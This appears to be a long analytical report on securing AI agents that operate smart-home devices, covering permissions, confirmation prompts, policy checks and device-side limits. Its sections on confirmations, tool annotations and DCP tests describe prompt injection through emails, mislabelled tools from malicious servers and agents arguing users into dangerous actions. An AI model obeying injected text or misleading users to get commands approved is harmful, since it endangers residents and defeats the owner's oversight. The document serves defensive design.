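No published benchmark appears to measure how agents control devices when their readings are stale. The closest, *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models notice that something in a home is wrong. Half of its 4,400 samples are normal. The abnormal ones include a humidifier that runs while the measured humidity keeps falling, and an air conditioner that cools while a heater is on. Some samples show the home at one moment, and others list device changes over time.

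The main score, F1, combines the share of problems a model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. On single moments, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.3% and GPT-5 79.0%. GPT-5 raised false alarms on only 5.5% of the normal samples, but it missed 31% of the problems.

Sequences, which are often necessary to spot a faulty sensor, were harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 67.6%, but raised an alarm on 78.2% of the normal sequences. A program that raised an alarm every time would have scored 66.7%, because half the sequences contained a problem. Zou and colleagues also found that models often attributed the problem to the wrong device, which matters if the agent then tries to correct it.

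An agent's stored memories can become outdated in the same way. It may have saved that plug 3 powers a lamp, but the plug may now power a heater. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when new information invalidates an old memory. The best model scored 55.2% across 400 scenarios on everyday topics, and models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. The test didn't involve devices, but a request to turn on "the lamp on plug 3" would contain the same kind of assumption.

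Scheduled commands can also fail without the agent knowing. In the simulator built by Seo and colleagues, as on real platforms, the agent receives confirmation only that a schedule exists. If a heater then fails to switch off at midnight, the agent gets no error message. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to check the home after a schedule had run and correct any mistakes. It recovered from at most 18.5% of its failures on schedules tied to another device finishing, and from none when two devices had to be coordinated. When the simulator reported failures immediately, GPT-4.1 recovered from between 55% and 67% of them. Immediate, accurate feedback from devices may therefore improve safety more than asking a model to double-check its work.

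Apart from these silent failures, the simulator is easier for an agent to control than a real house, because its sensors update every tenth of a second and never break.

### The same error rate for a lamp and an oven

Suppose an agent takes 50 actions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. Both numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

50 actions × 365 days × 1/1,000 ≈ 18 wrong actions a year

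If all 18 errors involve lamps, the residents will probably find them a minor annoyance. But if one of the 50 daily actions operates the oven, the same error rate gives 0.37 wrong oven actions a year, or about one every three years. Many of those would be harmless, such as a wrong temperature that somebody notices, but one could turn on the oven with a plastic tray inside while the family is out. To reduce wrong oven actions to one per century, the agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 36,500.

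The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every device. But a confusing device name could cause the same mistake every evening, and a request for a lamp could turn on the oven. Models also don't reliably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Farag and colleagues graded hazards by severity and found that models generally recognized the most severe ones well but did worse on the next level down, which includes running a microwave with a sponge inside.

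Existing benchmarks are much too small to confirm that an agent is safe enough to control an oven. *SMH-Bench* has 150 simple-command tasks. If a model passed all of them, its true error rate could still be as high as 2% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 50 actions a day, that would mean one wrong action a day on average. Confirming an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 consecutive tasks without an error, and confirming 1 in 36,500 would take about 110,000.

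Few researchers would run such tests on real ovens. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) connected agents to Home Assistant with dummy devices and real ones, including a smart light, but left out critical devices to limit the risk. Its experiments therefore can't show how an agent handles the most dangerous commands. A maximum running time built into the oven would limit the damage even if no one had proved that the model handles such commands reliably.

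## What the agent's permissions let it reach

An owner may prefer to keep an oven out of an agent's reach until someone can show that the agent operates it reliably. A command outside the agent's permissions fails whether an attacker or the model's own mistake prompted it. Narrow permissions also leave less room for confusion, since an agent that can reach only the office heater cannot turn on the one in the child's bedroom.

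How much a permission allows depends on which devices it covers, whether the agent can only read their state or also operate them, which operations it can perform, and how long the permission lasts. A platform can limit one of these tightly and another loosely. For example, a permission might cover a single garage door but let the agent open it as well as close it, and never expire.

### Over-privileged apps on SmartThings

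Platforms struggled to set these limits long before language models could control a house. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 SmartApps, small programs that outside developers wrote for Samsung's SmartThings platform, and compared what each app could do with what it needed to do.

SmartThings granted access in bundles called capabilities. The lock capability, for example, included both locking and unlocking, so an app that only needed to lock the door at night could also unlock it. More than 55% of the apps had excess access because the bundles were too coarse. Also, once a user let an app use a device for one purpose, the app could use all of that device's functions. An app that asked to read a lock's battery level could therefore operate the lock.

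The researchers built four attacks to show what this allowed: planting a new door code, stealing existing codes, switching off a home's vacation mode and setting off a false fire alarm.

Excess permissions are probably more dangerous in an agent than in a SmartApp. A SmartApp that never called the unlock command would not start calling it unless someone changed or exploited its code. An agent chooses its operations for each request, so it may use any permission it has, including one the owner forgot about. Excess permissions are also harder to identify in an agent. Fernandes and colleagues could compare an app's access with its code, but the access an agent needs depends on what the user asks for next.

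### Home Assistant's sets of tools

Home Assistant grants access to sets of tools rather than individual devices. The "Device control" set covers only the entities exposed to voice assistants. The "Home Assistant" set, which only administrators can use, lets an agent read everything, perform any action and reload integrations, the components that connect Home Assistant to devices and services. Integrations can add further sets, as the one for the building-control standard KNX does.

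An AI application normally connects through what Home Assistant calls the main URL. Home Assistant's documentation gives these options for it:

| Option | In a new installation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expose all AI tools | On | Offers every set, including sets that integrations add later |
| AI tools | No effect until the owner turns off "Expose all AI tools" | Lets the owner choose individual sets |
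| Require an administrator account | On | Refuses all other accounts; the owner cannot lift this rule while the URL offers the "Home Assistant" set |
| Read-only | Off | Offers only tools marked as not changing anything |

Under these defaults, Home Assistant applies the list of exposed entities to only one set of tools, so the list does not limit what the agent can reach. Suppose an owner hides the front-door lock from voice assistants and then connects Claude through the main URL. The "Device control" tools leave out the lock, but the same connection includes the "Home Assistant" set, which the agent can use to read the lock's state and then operate the lock with a tool named "Call action".

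The broader set is useful for troubleshooting, since an agent can't find out why an automation failed last night without reading logs and entities that owners wouldn't normally expose to a voice assistant. The administrator rule stops other members of the household from connecting an agent with this much access, but it also leads an owner who follows the defaults to sign the agent in with the most powerful account in the house.

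Two homes running the same version may have different settings. If the owner set up the integration before the "Expose all AI tools" and administrator options existed, both options stay off and the AI application keeps the sets the owner originally selected. An owner who knows the defaults therefore still has to check the settings.

Read-only mode removes the device-control tools, the tool for reloading integrations, and "Call action". It relies on each tool's label, so if an integration's developer wrongly labeled a tool as harmless, the agent could still use it to change something.

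It also applies only to the main URL. Each set has its own URL, listed on the same settings page, and these URLs ignore every option in the table. An owner could switch on read-only mode, copy the URL below the main one by mistake, and connect an agent that can still operate devices.

Home Assistant offers a text snapshot of the exposed entities, and its documentation suggests using it to check what the AI application sees. The snapshot is a useful test when the connection is limited to "Device control". Under the defaults, it could mislead the owner because it omits the hidden entities that the agent can read through the other set.

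### A home with 40 entities

An example home has 40 entities, 12 of them exposed to the agent. The exposed entities are seven lamps, two thermostats, a speaker, a smart plug and a script called "Leaving home". The 28 hidden ones are a front-door lock, a garage door, a water valve, a motorized roof window, an alarm panel, two cameras, two phone trackers, 11 sensors, five automations and three more scripts. The sensors and trackers only report information, so 27 of the 40 accept commands.

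The table shows what an agent could do with five different connections, assuming that no integration has added another set of tools.

| Connection | What the agent can read | What the agent can operate directly |
|---|---|---|
| Main URL, default settings | All 40 entities, logs and history | All 27 that accept commands, plus any other action in Home Assistant |
| Main URL, all sets, read-only on | All 40 entities, logs and history | Nothing |
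| Main URL, "Device control" only | The 12 exposed entities | The 12 exposed entities |
| Main URL, "Device control" only, read-only on | The 12 exposed entities | Nothing |
| Individual URL for the "Home Assistant" set, with read-only on for the main URL | All 40 entities, logs and history | All 27 that accept commands, plus any other action in Home Assistant |

The individual URL for "Device control" gives the same reach as the main URL limited to that set.

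Read-only mode and limiting the agent to "Device control" protect against different harms. An agent with only the first limit can still read the phone trackers, while one with only the second can't read them but can switch on the smart plug. The owner's choice should depend on what the agent is for. An agent that only reports on the heating could have both limits, but one that dims the lights can't be read-only.

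An owner can also connect the same host to both the main URL, in read-only mode with all sets, and the individual URL for "Device control". The agent can then read all 40 entities but directly operate only 12. This suits an owner who wants help with troubleshooting but doesn't want the agent to control the lock.

Within "Device control", the owner can't let the agent control a lamp but only read a thermostat, because exposing an entity allows both reading and control. The owner also can't limit the values the agent sets, so an agent with access to the thermostat can set any temperature the device accepts, much as the SmartThings lock capability included unlocking.

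### Google Home's limits on outside agents

Google Home MCP lets an agent reach more devices than a carefully configured Home Assistant does, but it blocks at least one dangerous action regardless of what the user chooses. In an announcement quoted by Engadget, Google describes access to "all of the devices and event history". Constantin also reports that a connected agent can reach every device, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs that use the Matter standard.

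Google's launch materials and the coverage of them describe no way to limit an agent to certain devices or to read-only access. Users seem to have no setting that would connect an agent to the lamps but not the oven, so they may be unable to follow Digital Trends' advice to give the AI "the keys one permission at a time". Their main choice is whether to authorize the connection at all.

Four of the five tools on Google's server read information, and the fifth, `run_home_actions`, operates devices. A host that lets the user switch off individual tools could therefore make the connection read-only by disabling `run_home_actions`. This would stop an agent that uses only the tools the host provides from sending commands, but the access token would still allow device control, so someone who stole it could operate the devices.

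Google does keep one kind of data separate. Access to familiar-face data requires a household manager's permission and, according to *Agents At The Door*, at least one compatible camera with facial recognition switched on. Without the manager's permission, an agent may still be able to describe a visitor from the footage, but it wouldn't get the visitor's name from Google's face data.

The ban on unlocking doors covers a small part of what Google considers sensitive. Google's March 2026 developer policies require device makers to ask for a second proof of identity, such as a PIN, before any operation that leaves a device disabled or less secure. Their examples include turning off a camera, disabling a security system and unlocking a door. A Google help page from the same month describes a broader limit on the Google Home extension in the Gemini app, which can't perform some actions on gates,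 cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. It is unclear whether Home MCP has the same limits or only the ban on unlocking. For an owner whose garage has a motorized door and leads into the house, whether the agent can open that door matters more than the ban on unlocking.

Google's policies also prohibit integrations that make passenger vehicles move or that control pool covers from inside the home. If device makers comply, an agent can't reach these functions through Google Home, however broad its permissions are.

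### Permissions that grow or outlast the connection

At launch, agents could not create automations through Home MCP. Google removed this limit within eight weeks. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* reports that an update dated 11 November 2026 lets agents reach more devices and create and manage household routines. The wider device support suggests that September's claim of "all of the devices" was an overstatement.

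A routine may outlast the access of the agent that created it. If an agent sets a heater to turn on every morning and the owner then disconnects the agent, the routine will probably keep running, since Google Home executes it without the agent. An owner who cancels access after a suspicious command should also check the routines. In *SMH-Bench*, agents failed far more often at automations than at simple commands. It is unclear whether the ban on unlocking doors covers a routine that an agent has created or edited.

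Home Assistant's "Expose all AI tools" option can widen access in a similar way. If the owner later installs an integration that brings its own set of tools, an agent that is already connected can use them without a new decision by the owner. Choosing the sets by hand prevents this, but the owner then has to add each new set the agent should have.

Neither platform's published instructions explain how to grant access for a limited period, such as a weekend when the owner wants help with a faulty thermostat. An OAuth access token may expire quickly, but the host can usually renew it without asking again, so the owner has to remember to disconnect the agent to end its access.

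Disconnecting the agent doesn't erase information it has already read. Google's developer policies let software that uses its Home APIs keep data for at most 10 days and forbid using that data to train AI models. It is unclear how these rules apply to Home MCP, because the March version of the policies predates the product. The user creates the Google Cloud project for the connection, so the user might count as the developer who has to comply. A chat application that saves conversations could easily keep a month-old summary of who came home and when.

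The same policies tell developers to request only the data they need for an application's main features. This is sensible advice for a home agent too, but a user can't follow it closely if the platform only lets them connect the agent to the whole house.

### Effects beyond the permitted devices

Even a correctly configured list of 12 entities doesn't contain everything the agent can affect. In the example home, the garage door is hidden, but the exposed "Leaving home" script switches off the lamps, lowers the heating and opens the garage door. An agent limited to "Device control" can't operate the door directly, but it can run the script, and Home Assistant then opens the door. The owner may have approved the script based on its name without considering each command in it.

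Automations extend the agent's reach without the agent having to run them. Suppose the owner wrote one last summer that opens the roof window when the bedroom gets too hot. The window and the automation are both hidden from the agent, but it can still open the window:

1. The agent sets the bedroom thermostat to 28 degrees, which its permission allows.
2. The room gradually warms up.
3. The temperature sensor passes 26 degrees, the limit in the automation.
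4. Home Assistant opens the roof window.

The thermostat affects the window only through the air temperature in the bedroom, so no list of software permissions shows the connection. The delay also makes the cause harder to find. Home Assistant would record that a temperature reading triggered the automation that opened the window, and the owner would have to look further back to find the agent's command. An attacker who knew about the automation could open the window this way, and an agent could do so by accident while trying to warm a cold guest.

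A similar gap arises with the heater on a smart plug, described earlier. Google's policies require makers to describe device types accurately, and Google may remove an integration that presents a space heater as a dimmable light. This helps with appliances that have their own network connection, but not with an ordinary fan heater on a smart plug, because the plug's maker has described the plug correctly.

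With Home Assistant's default settings, an agent can also cause harm by turning off an automation, since automations are entities too. One of the five in the example closes the water valve when a sensor detects a leak. The agent could disable it while tidying up automations that rarely run. This wouldn't move any device, so the owner might not notice until a pipe burst months later.

An owner can reduce these indirect effects by checking what each exposed entity can trigger. For a script, the owner would read every command in it. For a lamp or thermostat, the owner would search for automations that respond to its state or to the temperature, light or sound it produces. An agent could help with this search, as Claude did with a similar one when Bhutani had it look for leftover entries in his system. But the agent would need to read the hidden automations, which is a reason to give it broad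 read-only access for the review and then disconnect it. The owner would also have to tell it what is plugged into each smart plug.

### What a Matter device can check

Having the device enforce the limits could be safer, since the device is the last point where software can refuse a command. Matter, a standard managed by the Connectivity Standards Alliance, supports this by having every device store an access control list. Each entry gives one or more controllers, such as a hub, a level of access and can restrict that access to certain functions of the device.

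The main levels are View, which lets a controller read the device's state; Operate, which adds normal use, such as switching on a lamp; Manage, which adds changes to lasting settings; and Administer, which adds control of the access list. In principle, this is close to what a home agent needs. An owner might want to give an agent Operate access to the lamps, View access to the thermostat and no access to the lock.

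The difficulty is that the agent usually doesn't appear in the list. In a typical home, the command travels like this:

1. The agent asks the tool server to switch on a plug.
2. The tool server passes the request to the hub, which in Home Assistant's case belongs to the same system.
3. The hub sends the plug a Matter command under the hub's own identity.
4. The plug finds the hub in its access list, usually with Administer access, and switches on.

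The plug runs the same check whether a command originates from the owner's app, an automation or an agent. It can verify that the hub sent the command, but the Matter command doesn't identify who asked the hub to send it. A rule on the plug that restricted the hub to View access would block the agent's commands, but it would also block those from the owner's app and every automation that uses the hub.

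An owner could give the agent's tool server its own Matter identity. In Matter, a fabric is a group of devices and controllers that share a root of trust, and a device can belong to several fabrics at once. If the owner joined only the lamps to a second fabric run by the tool server, the lock would have no entry for that server and would refuse its commands, even if someone took over the server.

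This arrangement takes considerable effort, however. The controller that sets up a new fabric on a device normally receives Administer access within that fabric, so the arrangement limits which devices the agent can reach but not what it can do to them. To give the server only Operate access, the owner would need another controller to administer the fabric and write narrower access entries, which consumer apps seldom let people edit. The arrangement also would not cover devices that use other standards. For most households, the hub or the tool server will therefore have to distinguish the agent from the owner.

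### A separate account for the agent

In Home Assistant, the simplest way to make that distinction is to create an account for the agent. The individual URL for "Device control" is the only one of its kind that doesn't require an administrator, so an ordinary account is sufficient. An owner could set it up as follows:

1. Create a user named after the agent, without administrator rights.
2. Review the list of exposed entities, and remove heaters, unclear plugs and scripts with wide effects.
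3. Copy the individual URL for "Device control" into the AI application.
4. Log in as the new user when Home Assistant's sign-in page opens.
5. Ask the agent for the state of a hidden entity, such as the lock, and make sure it can't provide it.

Home Assistant will reject this account if someone later enters the main URL with its default settings or the URL for the "Home Assistant" set. The owner can also delete the account without affecting anyone else's login, and can tell the agent's commands from their own wherever Home Assistant records the user.

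For a read-only agent, the owner would have to use the main URL instead, turn off "Expose all AI tools", select only "Device control", drop the administrator requirement (which restricts the account) and switch on read-only mode (which restricts only the URL). This works, but someone could still connect the same account through the individual URL and operate the 12 exposed entities.

A separate account for the agent protects better against the model's mistakes than against someone who sends requests to Home Assistant directly. Home Assistant's instructions for MCP describe restrictions on URLs and accounts, but none on the access token. An ordinary Home Assistant user can generally operate devices through the normal interface whether or not the owner has exposed them to voice assistants. Someone who steals the agent's token, or an agent that can run its own programs and find the token on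 the computer, might therefore be able to control devices that are not on the list of exposed entities.

Some tool servers add their own limits. groupthink-dev's *Google Home / Nest MCP Server*, an unofficial server for Nest devices, blocks all device commands until the owner enables them, and asks for double confirmation of destructive ones. Home Assistant does the opposite by default and lets the agent act unless the owner restricts it. The Nest server's restriction is only as reliable as its code, and an independent project offers less assurance of reliability than a large platform. Still, starting with read-only access is safer for people who never open the settings.

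It is less clear whether a separate account would help with Google Home. According to a Google help page from January 2025, people who share a home can have Admin access, meant for trusted partners who manage the home together, or Member access, meant for people who need limited control. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reports that an owner can decide whether a Member has access to the activity history, including camera and lock logs, and to device and home settings.

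An owner could try inviting a second Google account as a Member without access to history and connecting the agent through that account. If Home MCP respects these roles, the agent would lose access to the logs that a burglar would find most useful. Google hasn't said publicly whether Home MCP respects them, or whether a Member can use it under someone else's subscription. The agent would still be able to control devices, including the oven.

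### Household members, guests and tenants

Platforms assign permissions to accounts, but several people may talk to the same agent. Google lets children under 13 join a home as Members if they belong to the family's Google group, and according to CE Pro, they can then do things such as turn lights on and off and play music. If a parent with Admin access connects an agent and leaves it open on the kitchen tablet, a child who uses it gets the agent's permissions instead of their own.

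A guest using the same tablet could ask the agent when the family usually leaves for work. For a shared screen, the owner should therefore choose permissions that suit the least trusted person likely to use it, even if this makes the agent less useful to the owner. The owner can keep a second agent with broader access on a personal phone.

Home Assistant's documentation describes a single list of entities exposed to voice assistants, and "Device control" uses that list for every connected AI application. A parent therefore can't use separate accounts to give their own agent access to the oven and limit a teenager's agent to the bedroom lamps. Removing the oven from the list also removes it from the household's voice assistant. Families who need different limits would have to use another tool server or split the devices between two systems.

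Adults who share a home can also have conflicting interests. A partner may use an agent to track someone's movements, as described earlier, without that person knowing the agent exists. Google's policies prohibit security integrations from recording personal information about people other than the primary user without their consent. Google gives the example of a doorbell integration that records who may be at the door. A home agent asked to list the day's visitors would do much the same.

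A landlord who installed a rented home's devices and still controls the account could connect an agent for maintenance and ask it whether the heating works. The same permission would let the landlord ask whether anyone slept there at the weekend. On Google Home, the tenant can't rely on a per-device limit to prevent this. The landlord would have to transfer the home to an account the tenant controls, or remove the indoor sensors and cameras.

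When a tenant or housemate moves out, the owner has to remove the person's account, cancel its access tokens and check for routines or automations that the agent created. If the person joined the devices to a separate Matter fabric, the owner must remove that fabric too, because a controller in it may be able to operate the devices without the owner's hub.

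## Checks by the platform and the device before an action

An agent that has permission to use a heater may still try to switch it on at the wrong time. Its command passes through the host, the tool server, the device platform and the heater, and each of these can block it. The host can do so first, usually by asking the user to approve the command.

### Where the user confirms a command

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. The inputs matter most on a home platform, because a user who sees only "Allow run_home_actions?" can't tell whether the command is for a lamp or an oven. Even the inputs don't help much if the platform lists the heater as "plug 3".

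A confirmation prompt is weakest when the model writes it. A model that has followed an instruction in an email can describe the heater command as a routine adjustment, and in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, the user's "yes" counted as consent to a question they hadn't understood. Fixed software could instead build the question from the command, for example "Turn on the bedroom heater with no end time?" Anthropic follows a similar principle in an automated checker for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's own messages are removed from the checker's input so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. The agent's explanation could mislead a tired person in the same way.

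The safety of a confirmation also depends on which program returns the user's answer. Under the current MCP specification, a tool server can pause a call and request more input from the user. The server writes the question, but the host displays it and sends back the reply. A faulty or hijacked host could therefore approve the command without showing the user the question. A prompt in the platform's own app avoids this risk because it doesn't go through the host.

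The comparison below is an inference from how each method works.

| Where the user confirms | Who writes the question | How an unwanted command could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation with the agent | The model | The wording misleads the user |
| In a host window that shows the tool's inputs | The host, using the model's inputs | The user has chosen "always allow", or doesn't recognize the device |
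| In a form that the tool server requests | The tool server | The host answers without asking the user |
| In the platform's app | The platform | The user approves out of habit, or someone else has the phone |
| With a PIN on a keypad or in the platform's app | The platform or device maker | Someone else has learned the PIN |
| With a button on the device | Often nobody, since many buttons have no screen | Someone presses it without knowing which command is waiting |

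A PIN offers much less protection if the user types it into the conversation, because it becomes part of the model's input and the agent could reuse it for another command. It is unclear how Home MCP handles the PIN or similar proof that Google requires for some security-related operations.

A person who has to press a button on the oven can look inside first and see the plastic tray, which no app allows. But this requirement also prevents the owner from preheating the oven on the way home, which may be why they wanted an agent to control it.

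Any of these prompts could stop the stranger's email from switching on the bedroom heater, if the user reads the prompt and the platform blocks the action when the user doesn't respond. But they would not stop a malicious camera server from copying images after the user has approved an ordinary request to view them.

### How often people approve without checking

The best figures on approval habits come from Claude Code, which traditionally asked software developers for permission before it ran commands. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless, and the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

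Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

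These figures may not apply to homes. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a request to turn on an oven is easier to understand than a shell command. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing manual approval with its own automated checker. But the decline over a session is a good reason not to ask the user to approve every minor action, such as turning on a lamp. If an agent takes 50 actions a day and only two involve heat, asking about only those two gives the user a better chance of noticing a strange request.

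According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have also turned off permission prompts, either by choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands or by using a mode that skips permission checks.

This habit would be riskier with a general-purpose home tool. Home Assistant describes Claude's "always allow" choice as applying to a tool, and one tool may control both lamps and heaters. A user who is tired of approving lamp commands could then also remove the prompt for the heater. Tool servers could reduce this problem by offering separate tools for low-risk and high-risk devices.

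Users may soon see fewer prompts even if they don't change their settings. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use automated checks by default starting the following week. It is unclear whether the new default covers tools from a home server.

The automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. But in an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which a coding agent had gone further than the user authorized. Both tests involved software, and a checker that can detect a destructive shell command may lack the information that plug 3 powers a heater. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it would be sensible for them to review commands to an oven too.

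### Why tool annotations cannot enforce a limit

A host can use tool annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour, to decide when to ask the user for approval. The MCP project's own review of these hints lists four (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool's author omits a hint, the host should assume the more cautious value.

| Annotation | What it indicates | Default | Example in a home |
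|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | True for reading a thermostat |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something instead of only adding to it | True | True for deleting an automation |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | True for "close the door", false for "press the door button" |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | True for a web search |

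A host might skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. The hint about repetition is especially useful for machines because, if the reply to "press the door button" gets lost, a second press could reopen a garage door that had just closed.

The specification lets clients rely on annotations only from trusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, states that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from untrusted servers. A malicious server can label a tool that opens the garage as read-only. In practice, according to the project's review, most clients treat a server as trusted because the user chose to install it. This practice would not have protected people who installed postmark-mcp.

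Even honest annotations fit home devices poorly. An annotation applies to a whole tool, whatever the inputs, so a tool that controls both lamps and ovens has the same label for both. If its author marks it as destructive, the host may require approval every time the tool switches a lamp. The word "destructive" also comes from software, where it distinguishes deleting a file from adding one. Turning on a heater deletes nothing, so an author could reasonably label the tool as non-destructive.

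The project separates hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which software enforces. It advises putting any limit that must hold into authorization, network controls or an isolated runtime environment. With Home Assistant's read-only option, for example, the platform itself enforces the label by withholding every tool not marked as read-only.

If a server labels its tools accurately, annotations can keep a cautious host from automatically approving a tool that deletes automations. They don't stop a server that deliberately mislabels its tools, and they don't help the model resist an injected instruction.

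An interest group in the Model Context Protocol project is reviewing six proposals to change the protocol's tool annotations. Some would help a host recognize risky combinations of tools, such as one that reads strangers' messages and another that can send private data elsewhere. Once an agent had used the first tool, the host could require approval for actions it would normally allow. The same approach could protect a home where an agent reads email and then tries to operate a heater.

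### A policy check for a heater and a garage door

A policy check applies the owner's rules to each command. The example below could run in the tool server or the device platform. It takes five inputs and returns one of three answers: allow, ask the user, or refuse.

```text
function check(entity, action, time, occupancy, source):

    if source == "owner_app":
        return ALLOW

    # The rules below apply to agents and unknown sources.

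    if entity.type is "lock" or "alarm":
        return REFUSE

    if entity.type is "heater":
        if action == "turn_off":
            return ALLOW
        if occupancy != "someone_home":
            return REFUSE
        return ASK

    if entity.type is "garage_door" and action == "open":
        if time >= 22:00 or time < 06:00:
            return REFUSE
        return ASK

    if entity.type is "light":
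        return ALLOW

    return ASK
```

These are the results for five commands from an agent:

| Command | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the hall lamp | Any time | Allow |
| Turn on the bedroom heater | Everyone is away | Refuse |
| Turn on the bedroom heater | Someone is home | Ask |
| Open the garage door | 23:30 | Refuse |
| Turn on "plug 3", which the platform lists as a light but which powers a heater | Everyone is away | Allow |

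The second result doesn't depend on why the agent sent the command. The rule blocks the command whether the agent followed instructions in a stranger's email or confused two heaters. The last result is wrong because the platform's record is wrong, and no rule that uses only that record can detect the mistake.

The software has to identify a command's source from something it can verify, such as the account or token used to send it. If the model could fill in the source, an injected instruction could make it write "owner_app". Giving the agent a separate account lets the software identify the agent's commands, but the software still can't tell whether the user wanted a command or text in an email prompted it. The host would have to report that the agent had read outside text, and the platform would have to trust that report.

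Occupancy is also uncertain. A phone left on the kitchen table can make an empty house look occupied. The check in the example blocks requests to turn on a heater when occupancy is unknown. This is safer for an empty house, but it could leave a frail resident cold if a sensor fails. The resident could still use the owner's app or the heater's own controls.

The check covers only commands that pass through it. If it runs in one tool server, it does not cover commands that an agent sends through another. An agent with permission to edit the rules, or an attacker who can access them, as in the ha-mcp flaw, could remove the check before sending a command. So the owner should store the rules where the agent cannot change them.

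### Mesa-core and its developers' test

*Mesa-core*, the rule library for Home Assistant tool servers, similarly assigns each entity one of four modes: act freely, ask first, read-only or never. By default, the agent can operate lights freely, locks and alarm panels are off-limits, and everything else requires approval. These defaults are stricter than those of Home Assistant's own MCP server.

The owner can set rules for an entity, a room, a type of device or a whole integration. If several rules apply, the most restrictive one takes precedence. This prevents a general permission from overriding a specific ban, but it may make exceptions difficult. If everything in the bedroom needs approval, for example, a looser rule for the bedroom lamp apparently has no effect. Mesa-core blocks anything it can't verify. It can also limit values and times, such as the speaker volume after 10 p.m.

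Profiles add information that Home Assistant's device list may lack, including an entity's purpose, whether its actions can be undone, and which automations it may trigger. An owner could record that the "Leaving home" script opens the garage door and require approval for the script. The owner has to keep the profiles up to date.

When an action needs approval, mesa-core returns a confirmation challenge to the tool server. The announcement doesn't explain how the server makes sure a person answers it. If the server passes the challenge to the agent, the agent might be able to answer it itself.

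According to the announcement, Advanced Token Management (ATM) 2.0, a server with mesa-core, blocked 100% of actions on off-limits devices in a test, while servers without mesa-core blocked 10–16%. This result is self-reported, as the same GitHub account hosts both mesa-core and the test summary. The announcement doesn't state how many actions the test included, which models sent them, or which other servers were tested.

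A score of 100% is plausible, since a fixed rule that forbids a device should block every command to it. The test therefore shows mainly that the software works as intended. It doesn't measure how often mesa-core stops harmful commands to devices the owner has allowed.

ATM's own permissions could also account for some of the refusals, which makes it harder to credit the result to mesa-core. *Advanced Token Management (ATM)* describes tokens that start with no access until the owner adds read or write permission for particular devices. The comparison servers may have had permission to operate the devices that the test counted as off-limits. An independent test would need to give every server the same permissions and include some permitted but dangerous commands.

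### Device Context Protocol for small devices

The tool server can also check whether a command makes sense for the device. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a way to do this for devices with microcontrollers, the small, inexpensive chips in many lamps, sensors and appliances. These chips often have too little memory to run an MCP server.

In the Device Context Protocol (DCP), a program called the Bridge runs on a computer between the agent and the device. The Bridge holds a manifest, a file that lists each command the device accepts. An entry for a heater, adapted from Yang's lamp example, might look like this:

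```yaml
name: set_temperature
params:
  target: { type: float, unit: celsius, range: [5, 25] }
capability: heater.write
dry_run: true
```

Suppose a user thinks in Fahrenheit and asks for 72 degrees:

1. The agent calls the Bridge's temperature tool with the value 72.
2. The Bridge checks that the agent's token includes `heater.write` and hasn't expired.
3. It compares 72 with the permitted range and rejects the call before anything reaches the heater.
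4. If the agent corrects the value to 22, the Bridge converts the call into a short binary message and sends it to the heater.

The manifest also gives the model the unit, which may prevent the mistake. The `dry_run` setting lets the agent request a prediction of the result without changing the device. Yang recommends using it before irreversible actions. On a shared connection, the Bridge can sign each message so that the device can detect forged or altered ones.

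DCP adds 27.6 KB of program storage and 0.6 KB of working memory to the lamp software on an ESP32, a common microcontroller. The added storage exceeds the original target of 16 KB. Yang compares the added memory with a peak of 74 KB reported for IoT-MCP, an adaptation of MCP for small devices. On one board, a command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with DCP and 15.59 with a simpler format that did no checking, so the checks added almost no delay.

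To test the safety features, Yang gave five models 60 adversarial prompts for a lamp with three tools, which set its brightness, changed its label and restarted it. The models produced 675 usable calls. DCP rejected all 138 restart requests in the category that tested whether models would exceed their permissions, because the token didn't allow restarting. The MCP versions rejected none, because their tool definitions didn't include permissions of this kind. As with mesa-core, DCP got a perfect score largely because it had a rule that the alternatives lacked.

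In the prompt injection tests, DCP rejected 125 of 160 calls (78%), compared with 1% for the MCP versions. But in 153 of the calls, the model had only put the attacker's text into the lamp's label. The other seven tried to restart the lamp, and DCP rejected them all. Yang had added limits on the length and form of labels because DCP had accepted all such text in an earlier run. One figure caption in the paper still gives 50%, which matches DCP's score on a smaller set of 295 calls after that change.

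A conventional web interface with equally detailed limits scored the same as DCP. This suggests that the protection comes from writing strict limits, many of which an MCP server's author could also write. DCP's main advantages are that it includes such limits in the standard description of a device and works with much smaller chips.

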